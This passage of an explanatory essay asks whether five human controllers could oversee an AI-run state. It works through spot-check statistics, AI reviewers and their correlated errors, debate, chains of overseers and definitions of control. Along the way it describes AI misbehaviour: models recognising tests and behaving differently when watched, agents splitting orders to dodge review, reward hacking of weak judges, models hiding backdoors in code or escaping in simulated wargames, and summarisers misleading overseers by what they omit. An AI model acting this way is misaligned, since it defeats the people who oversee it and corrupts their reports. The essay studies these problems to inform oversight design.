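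In the second version, Max sets prices and firms decide what to buy and make, so a manager who wastes rubber loses money. Parson prefers a third version, in which buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to account for effects on other people, such as pollution.

Prices would suit controllers who are short of time. When rubber runs short, a planner who sets quantities has to decide whether the army, the bus companies or the farmers get fewer tyres. If the planner raises the price of rubber instead, thousands of buyers work out where they can do without it.

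But Max would set the prices, not the controllers. In Parson's preferred version, the tax or subsidy can differ from one transaction to the next. The American economy has about 560 million payments a day, so five people who together checked 600 a day would see one in 930,000. Their real control would be over Max's *objective function*, the formula that defines a good result.

Parson calls choosing that formula one of the two hardest questions about Max. If Max only corrects for pollution and monopoly, it may not need a full account of what is good for society. If it also considers how rich the buyer and seller are, somebody has to decide how much a poor person's gain counts relative to a rich person's. The formula could also be extended to new areas. Parson imagines a tax on firms that make their workers miserable, then asks what would stop a planner from taxing grumpy people or unpopular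 religions. Five people could debate a dozen weights in a formula, but they would struggle to foresee how those weights would affect a particular town.

### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns a particular time and place. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so its users use less without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

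Parson thinks sensors, company records and purchase data may now supply most of the information a planner needs, but concedes that skills people can't put into words are harder to capture. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that planning schemes like Max overlook how property, prices and profit generate information. An essay from the University at Buffalo adds that an AI planner would have to keep up with what all the other AI systems were doing and thinking.

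Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, took up Hayek's argument in Project Syndicate in 2023. He thinks the hope that AI could make central planning work is only a superficial answer to Hayek, whose main concern was how an economy adapts to change and produces new knowledge. He also points out that better information would not have prevented the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, because Stalin already had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

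The critics disagree with Parson about whether an AI can know enough to plan. This matters little to the controllers, because either way the five of them don't know enough to make a good decision about tyres. They should leave decisions to the firms and agents on the spot if Hayek is right, and to Max if Parson is right.

### What a short rulebook leaves open

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the study of control in machines and living things, put the problem in general terms. His law of *requisite variety* holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to be countered. With fewer responses, some of the disturbance gets through:

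number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose tyre deliveries can go wrong in 12 ways, the rulebook allows three responses, and no single response gives the same result for two different problems. There will then be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. The army wants only one outcome, tyres on its trucks, and it needs 12 responses to guarantee that.

Five people can still govern a country by rules under this law, because the variety can come from elsewhere. In the yearly Social Security increase, for example, it comes from the recipients' records.

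Few rules are that complete. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a ban on vehicles in a public park applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. The rule's author left a yes-or-no question open for each doubtful object. If there are 20 such objects, whoever applies the ban chooses among 2²⁰, or just over a million, ways to apply it that all fit its wording.

The controllers could settle more questions in advance by writing more rules. American federal regulations run to roughly 100 million words. If the five divided them equally and read at full speed, they would need 140 days to finish, and each would have read only a fifth. More rules would also conflict with each other more often, and the agents would have to resolve those conflicts too.

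AI agents have more room for choice than earlier automatic systems. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts them with programs that carry out a policy somebody wrote beforehand. An engineer can inspect and test such a policy before it runs. An agent works out what to do after it receives a goal, so the controllers have no plan to inspect when they approve the goal. An agent told to "keep the trucks running all winter at the lowest cost" might arrange a good tyre contract, or it might keep the trucks locked in a garage until March.

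### Limits that software can enforce

Foster recommends putting the most important limits outside the agent. Engineers would build a small, separate mechanism that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent chooses, instead of trying to prove that the agent will never choose one. For example, a bank's computer can refuse any payment above a set amount unless a controller has signed it. The mechanism is much simpler than the agent, so people have a better chance of checking that it works.

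A spending limit is probably the kind of rule that makes the best use of controllers' time, because they set it once and it applies to every payment afterwards. They would need to limit total spending as well as spending per agent. If each of the 33 million agents in the central estimate could spend $1,000 a day, together they could spend $33 billion a day.

A payment system can check a payment's amount or recipient, but it can't easily detect a bad reason for making it. A ban on cancelling army contracts would have saved the winter tyre contract, but it would also have kept the army paying suppliers who delivered nothing, until a controller found time to grant an exemption.

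### What 600 spot checks can rule out

Rules don't tell the controllers whether the agents are following them. For that, they could pick actions at random and examine them. Suppose a share *p* of all actions is bad. The chance that one randomly chosen action is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible, statisticians usually ask when that chance falls to 5%:

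(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the *rule of three*, if *n* random checks find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, all *n* checks would pass less than one time in 20.

The next table applies the rule to the controllers' 600 checks a day. In the last column, all 600 checks come from the 6.3 million irreversible actions a day in the central estimate.

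| Time without finding a failure | Checks | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad irreversible actions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 600 | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 32,000 |
| 30 days | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1,100 |
| One year | 219,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 87 |
| Nearly 14 years | 3 million | 1 in a million | 6 |

Sampling is very good at measuring common mistakes. Its precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of actions, so 600 checks measure the error rate of a country about as precisely as that of a town. The US government used a random sample of claims to estimate that 7.66% of traditional Medicare spending broke the programme's rules. If the same share of claims were faulty, five controllers making 600 checks a day would find about 46 and could estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. They could then order a fix that improved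 millions of claims they had never checked.

The rule of three also holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure she sees. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the controllers did no better, their 600 checks would be equivalent to about 82 perfect ones, and a day with no failures found would rule out only failure rates above 3.7%.

To rule out a one-in-a-million failure by sampling, the controllers would have to keep the same systems for the full 14 years. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, and a clean record for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

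### Disasters and cheats

A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent for routine matters but alarming if a failure could start a war. If one of the agents' 792 million actions in a day were catastrophic, a random sample of 600 would have a 1 in 1.3 million chance of including it, and the check would usually come after the action. Examining every action that involves weapons and sampling the rest would be far more sensible, but the controllers would need a reliable way to tell which actions involve weapons.

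Sampling also fails when the system behaves better during a check. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. Testing more cars in the laboratory would only have produced more passing results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

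AI models can also often recognise a test. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model would need this ability to cheat on tests, though having it doesn't mean the model will cheat.

Controllers could make cheating harder by sampling real work after it was finished, as the West Virginia team did in effect. An agent couldn't then know which of its actions somebody would examine, but it could know the odds. In the central estimate, each irreversible action has a 1 in 10,600 chance of review, so an agent with goals of its own could reasonably ignore the risk. A tax office makes up for rare audits with heavy penalties, but it is unclear what penalty would deter an AI system.

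### Who decides what is unusual?

In 1903 Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, advised managers to read only about unusually good or bad results. This became known as *management by exception*. For a small group, it is the most attractive substitute for reviewing everything, because it is meant to bring them exactly the cases they need to decide.

That promise depends on a very accurate filter. Suppose that 300 of each day's 792 million actions are serious enough to need a controller, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Each day it would send the controllers 297 serious actions and 792,000 false alarms. The controllers could review 600 of these a day, and would find a serious one about every four or five days. For them to review all 297 each day, the filter could wrongly flag no more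 than one harmless action in 2.6 million.

Simple criteria can sometimes identify nearly all the cases that the controllers need to review. A system that controls access to missiles, for example, can flag every launch order with few false alarms. Purposes, fairness and long-term effects are much harder to define, and the controllers would probably have to let AI systems decide which cases to flag on those grounds.

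Simple criteria are also easy to avoid. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime in 1986 to split transactions to avoid the report. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, pleaded guilty to this in 2015. After his bank asked about large withdrawals, he had taken out $952,000 in amounts below the limit. An AI agent might do something similar without intending to deceive anyone. If large orders wait two weeks for a signature and small ones go through at once, an agent rewarded for speed may learn to place small orders.

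Often the agent has to judge for itself whether to ask a person. Foster describes escalation as a trade-off between the burden of interrupting someone and the risk of acting alone, and notes that the agent may have to weigh the two. An agent that underestimates the risk then takes the wrong action without telling anyone.

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that studies of power paid too much attention to who wins open disputes, and that people also have power if they can keep a question from coming up. A controller might reject every proposal on her desk and still have no influence over the matters that somebody else classed as routine. To keep that power, the controllers would at least have to write the filter's criteria themselves and regularly examine a random sample of what it held back. The sample would show whether the filter often missed things,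 but with 600 checks a day it would have the same limits as any other sample.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial that combines rules, samples and exceptions. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It offers creams and gels but no pills, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

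Doctors review less as the trial goes on. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, doctors review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this as a weekly review, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) cites the company's account of a 10% sample each month. A doctor will also review every case involving a side effect or escalated by the system.

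To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious harm to any patient. If none of 500 patients were seriously harmed, the rule of three would show only that the rate of serious harm is below about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. This is weak evidence if millions of people are to use the system. It may be enough for mild acne, because the permitted treatments are fairly safe, and patients can see whether their skin is getting worse and message a doctor at any time. The state is therefore relying much more on the choice of a low-risk task than on the sample.

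The company does much of the oversight itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes it fully responsible for monitoring the service and specifies that the state is relaxing its rules without endorsing the technology.

An earlier Utah trial lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression, where mistakes could do more harm. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar schedule, in which doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic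 Response* (2026), a reply to a letter of concern from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with the doctors in the first five months, but the sample was small and the company's own doctors did the reviewing.

Utah's patients and pharmacists can report problems that the AI has missed. In an AI-run state, a soldier might complain about bad tyres, but nobody outside the system would notice a flaw in how it trained its next model.

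### Contracts and regulations in Washington

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a small cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in January 2025, came closer to the controllers' position. It had a few dozen staff at first, wide access to government records and far too much to read. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, a DOGE engineer named Sahil Lavingia built a tool that used AI models to pick out contracts the department could cancel and label them "munchable".

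The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and described it in June 2025. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. Lavingia told the model to spare direct patient care and to consider whether the department's own staff could do the work, which is rarely clear from a contract's opening pages. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

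The department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts by then. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. Lavingia told ProPublica he was sure mistakes had been made, and that he would never advise anyone simply to act on his code's output. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. No public record shows how thorough those reviews were, or how many contracts the tool wrongly left off its list.

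Five controllers could have spent five minutes on each of 2,000 flagged contracts and finished in under four days. They would have learned little about the unflagged ones, and a five-minute reader might well have accepted the invented $34 million. One engineer had written the few sentences that determined which contracts would come under threat. Earlier in 2025, before the tool existed, people outside the review had found the exceptions. Lawmakers and veterans' groups warned that some of the 875 contracts the department planned to cancel covered essential services, and the department paused the cancellations and then announced 585.

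DOGE also tried to sort federal regulations. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on an AI tool meant to find which of about 200,000 regulations no law required, and to help the government scrap about half of the total. At the housing department, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the paper that the tool had made several errors, in some places judging that a regulation was based on a misreading of the law when the reading was correct. The White House said it had not yet approved any single plan.

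At five minutes each, one controller could read the housing department's 1,083 sections in about nine days, so reading time was not the main obstacle there. To catch the tool's errors, a reviewer would have had to open the underlying law and understand it, which might well take two hours, as long as a full case. At two hours each, the five controllers would need about six weeks for the housing department's sections and 22 years for all 200,000 regulations.

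## Can AI systems review other AI systems on the controllers' behalf?

AI systems could read all 200,000 regulations, and the laws behind them, in far less than 22 years. The controllers could also use AI to review everything their agents do. One group of systems would do the work, and another, the AI reviewers, would read every record, write summaries and pass up only what a person needed to decide. If one page covered a thousand tyre orders instead of one, a controller could oversee a thousand times as many orders in the same time.

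AI companies already use AI systems to do some of this review. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its own programming agents. In about five months, the model read tens of millions of the agents' sessions and sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people. That is about seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. An AI reviewer can therefore reduce a very large volume of activity to an amount people can check, but the number of conversations it sent doesn't show how many problems it missed.

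### 63,000 false alarms a day

In the central estimate, the agents take 6.3 million irreversible actions a day. Suppose an AI reviewer reads every action, and one in 10,000 is harmful, or 630 a day. If the reviewer did as well as the checker in Anthropic's approval experiment, it would catch 89% of the harmful actions, about 560 a day, and let about 70 through.

If the reviewer also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless actions, it would raise 63,000 false alarms a day. Only one alarm in 113 would be real, and the controllers, who can do 600 reviews a day, would need 106 days to check one day's alarms. If they instead checked 600 of the alarms at random each day, they would find about five harmful actions a day. That is almost 90 times as many as they would find without the reviewer, when 600 random checks a day across all actions would find one harmful action about every 17 days.

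For the false alarms to fit into the controllers' day, the reviewer would need a much lower error rate:

highest false-alarm rate = reviews available ÷ harmless actions = 600 ÷ 6,300,000 ≈ 1 in 10,000

Even this is too generous, because the 560 real alarms also need attention. That would leave time for only 40 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about 1 in 160,000.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for an earlier version of the company's checker. A quick filter checks each action and blocks anything doubtful, then a slower step reviews whatever the filter blocked. The next table applies these rates to the controllers' case.

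| Reviewer | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms per day | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 536,000 | 42 |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 25,000 | 107 |

The second look removed most of the false alarms but missed more of the dangerous actions. The remaining 25,000 false alarms would still be about 40 times what the controllers could handle. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

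In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work. A reviewer would have to guess far more often what five controllers wanted if they had never mentioned most of their agents' tasks.

Anthropic keeps the alarms manageable by sending few of them to people. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the controllers copied this, the reviewer could stop 560 harmful actions a day without taking any of their time, and most of the 63,000 false alarms would only require an agent to try again. But the reviewer would then make the final decision on those actions, and some,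 such as sending an ambulance, can't wait for a second attempt.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Nobody could hold an AI reviewer to one false alarm in 10,000 if people disagree about a much larger share of cases.

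### Second opinions

A second AI reviewer could catch some of what the first one missed. If each misses 11% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both would miss about 1.2% of harmful actions (0.11 × 0.11). The number that get through would fall from about 70 a day to about eight.

If the errors are related, the gain is smaller. For two reviewers that each miss a share *m*, with a correlation *r* between their errors,

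share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 gives 1.2%, and a correlation of 1 gives the original 11%. If two copies of one model read the same record, the correlation between their errors would be close to 1, so the second copy would add almost nothing. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.56, and assumes that each reviewer flags 1% of harmless actions.

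| Arrangement | Missed per day, independent | Missed per day, correlated | False alarms per day, independent | False alarms per day, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 | 70 | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| Two, either can raise an alarm | 8 | 42 | 125,000 | 90,000 |
| Two, both must agree | 131 | 96 | 630 | 36,000 |

If the two reviewers' errors were independent, flagging an action only when both agreed it was harmful would cut false alarms to almost exactly the number the controllers could read, though more harmful actions would get through. If their errors were correlated, the same rule would leave 60 times as many false alarms as the controllers could read.

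The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI models judged which of two answers to a question was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Reviewing a government's actions is a different task, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

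Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into a number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of evidence:

effective judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

By this formula, the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1.8. Ten judges built from weaker models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Retraining one of these weaker models from a different random start added only 0.11 of a judge.

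Other researchers have found similar results on different tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so on ambiguous sentences the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't. Legal questions leave less room for this kind of ambiguity. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

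People seem to differ more in their mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A ministry of human reviewers would therefore have an advantage over equally skilled AI reviewers, because one person would more often notice what another had missed.

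Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. An AI reviewer could therefore approve a bad tyre order for the same reason the agent placed it.

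The controllers could choose reviewers that differ from one another. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time.

### Letting a weaker judge decide

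AI reviewers much weaker than the agents they check would share fewer of the agents' mistakes but might not understand their work. The controllers might not understand it either if the agents outperformed human experts. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways that people or weaker AI systems could, with help from AI, supervise more capable systems.

In one such method, *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that false claims would be hard to defend against an opponent that could expose them.

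Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the army's purchasing agent forecasts tyre demand through a calculation of a million simple yes-or-no steps. It writes down the result of every step. Its opponent either accepts the whole calculation or points to one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Identifying the step takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and checking it takes three more, for its result and two inputs:

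bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

A billion steps would need only about 33 bits.

The controllers could apply the same idea to a whole day's work. The agents would claim that none of their 6.3 million irreversible actions was harmful, and AI critics would look for the worst exceptions. The controllers would then read only the disputed cases, with arguments from both sides. This is the strongest argument for AI review, because the time the controllers spend would depend on the number of serious disputes and hardly at all on the number of actions.

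The proof assumes that the debaters are extremely capable and that an honest one can always answer a dishonest one. The question must also break down into steps with definite answers, as the arithmetic in a forecast does. Whether a supplier deserved to lose its contract usually can't be broken down this way. And if the critics shared the agents' blind spots, nobody would dispute the resulting mistakes.

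Experiments with human judges show modest gains from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below chance partly because the researchers ensured that about half of the participants began with a wrong belief about the topic. Advice from a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help.

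An accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly better than tossing a coin. People reached 65.3% by combining their answers in a weighted vote. The controllers could vote too, but five of them would have to spend time on each case. Debate helped some AI judges, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most showed no comparable gain.

Debate seems to help when the critic has useful information and the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable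 difference. Relying on one critique would suit people who have only five minutes per case, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

Critics may also help train better agents. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its replies to 150 words. Controllers who rewarded a summariser whenever they liked its reports could likewise train it to convince them of things that are false.

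These methods are still experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, as of October 2026 there was no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Chains of reviewers

The controllers could also try to bridge a large gap in ability with a chain of smaller steps. A model they already trust would check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passed, it would check the next, and so on up to the strongest agents.

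Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work. They had models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent called Houdini. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

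If Houdini's rating in a game is 400 points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins one time in 11. A model's skill in a game can rise faster or more slowly than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured how the two are related in each game. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the strongest model's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

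| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success | What happens as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters hardly do |
| Mafia | Help to identify the player who is secretly the killer | 13.5% | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
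| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. As the gap grows, its success rate settles at about 50%, while success in the other games generally keeps falling. These figures assume the best number of links for each game. Adding links makes each step easier, but every link has to work. If ten links each work 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, longer chains work best for larger gaps. In Backdoor Code, two links work best over a limited range of gaps, and a single link works better beyond that range.

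Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when the process has to succeed repeatedly. If each new model carries a 10% chance of permanent failure and the controllers introduce two models a year, their chance of still being in control falls to half in a little over three years. With a 1% chance per model, this would take about 34 years.

The games are much simpler than government, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Engels and colleagues told some of the models to act as opponents, and they calculated the results for chains without testing any. The low success rates probably exaggerate the difficulty of catching honest mistakes, because an agent that misjudges tyre demand isn't trying to hide it. The controllers could also keep the gap between reviewers and agents small by using their strongest models as reviewers, but those models are the most likely to share the agents'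 mistakes.

### Who writes the summary?

At full speed, the controllers can read 714,000 words a day. If a report on the day's 6.3 million irreversible actions took up all their reading time, it would have about one word for every nine actions. The summariser would have to leave out nearly everything, and it could mislead them without writing anything false. For example, it could report that agents replaced 212 slow suppliers and saved $9 million, but leave out that agents cancelled the army's only contract for winter tyres.

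James March and Herbert Simon described this kind of influence in their 1958 book *Organizations*. They used the term *uncertainty absorption* for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on only the conclusions. Readers can't easily check the conclusions and have to rely on their confidence in the writer.

Summaries can also make people much better reviewers. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, but only 24% when they saw a fuller display of the facts. Most of the improvement came from the added information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but that difference could have been chance. Whoever chose the facts for the controllers could therefore change how many unsafe requests they approved by more than a factor of two.

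The controllers could limit this power by asking rival summarisers for separate reports and by specifying what each report must contain. Foster suggests including an agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. The controllers could also keep the agents' own explanations from the reviewers, since Anthropic found that its checker did worse when it also read those. But a summariser that followed all these rules would still decide which few of the 6.3 million actions to mention.

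Another AI could check the summariser, and a third could check the second, but only the controllers could check the last reviewer. They could plant harmful orders and see how many it caught, though this would test only for kinds of harm they had already thought of. To find other kinds, they would have to sample the actions it had approved. If it missed 70 harmful actions a day, about one in 90,000 approved actions would be harmful. Even if the controllers spent all 600 daily reviews on this and recognised every harmful action they saw, they would find one about every five months. If two reviewers with independent errors cut the misses to eight a day, finding one would take almost four years, and by then the controllers would probably have replaced both models.

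## When does delegation become AI autonomy?

Controllers who find one harmful action every five months know very little about what their systems are doing, but they may still be in charge. Suppose a woman owns a factory but never visits it or reviews its decisions. If she tells the manager to make bicycles instead of prams, and the factory starts making bicycles, she still controls it. Low coverage alone doesn't show that power has moved to the AI systems.

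*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, separates the decisions an agent has permission to make from how independently it makes them in practice. Controllers can look up the permissions they granted, but to judge how independently the agent acts, they need a clear idea of what being in control means.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who warn about losing control to AI often don't define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. By this definition, a country could prosper without its controllers being in control, if the AI systems would have made it prosper whatever the controllers wanted.

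Chin and colleagues list four requirements. One is that the controllers must be able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic may lose her whole trip if she insists on her original flight instead of booking a later one. Controllers could lose this ability even if their systems pursued last year's goals perfectly, for instance if changing the systems had become too expensive.

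They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. For example, the army's stock records show how many tyres are left, and an agent decides to buy more and places an order. If the records are a month out of date, good decisions and fast deliveries won't help much.

Requisite variety means having enough different responses for the problems that come up, and those responses must come fast enough. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A controller may have the power to cancel any order in the country but hardly ever use it, because she has no time to find the orders worth cancelling.

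Finally, the subsystems' goals must be compatible with those of the whole wherever they affect it. A delivery company's driver can learn the guitar at weekends without affecting his work. But if he steals the parcels, the company has lost control of its deliveries, even though the truck runs well and the driver gets what he wants. Stricter rules also have a drawback, because a driver who may never leave his route can't avoid a closed road.

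Control can fail at one level of a system but not at another. A company that loses one truck can send a replacement and still deliver on time, though it probably couldn't if an earthquake stopped most of its trucks. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, Chin and colleagues argue, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late, if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

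Whether the five controllers have lost control therefore depends on which decisions are meant. They might know nothing about tyre purchases and still decide whether the country goes to war. It would be much worse if AI systems made that decision while the controllers spent their days reviewing tyre orders.

### A stricter standard

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that people would either give power to superhuman AI or lose power to it, and that many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. In a later essay, he says meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed and complexity that controlling it would be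 impossible or meaningless.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has an earlier list, made up of comprehension, instruction and control. In that list, control includes being able to regain command of a situation when people can't understand or instruct the system in the normal way.

The five properties describe people's power over an AI system, while Chin and colleagues ask whether people can get what they want. These two standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a system gives its controllers everything they ask for, but nobody can switch it off. Chin and colleagues' definition could count them as being in control, because they set goals and achieve them. Under the stricter standard of the five properties, they are not in control, because they can't shut the system down.

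The stricter standard is better at identifying danger. The claim that a system reliably does what its controllers want is partly a prediction, and if that prediction is wrong, people who can't override the system or shut it down have no remedy. But the standard may be too strict for any government to meet, since no president fully understands what the tax office is doing or could close it for long.

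In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A superior with too little time to investigate may approve whatever a subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

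### Four tests

Together, these accounts suggest four tests that the controllers could apply to any matter they have delegated.

| Test | Requirement for control | Property of the AI system | How the controllers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change: would the outcome change if they wanted something else? | Setting goals, aligned subsystems | People can change its goals | Give a few districts different orders and compare the results |
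| Notice: would they notice a departure from their wishes? | Sensing | People can understand it | Plant a departure and see whether they hear about it |
| Reverse: could they reverse it in time? | Intervening, requisite variety | People can limit and override it | Order a reversal and time it |
| Do without: could they do without the system? | Replacing goals and the means to them | People can shut it down | Switch it off in one province for a week |

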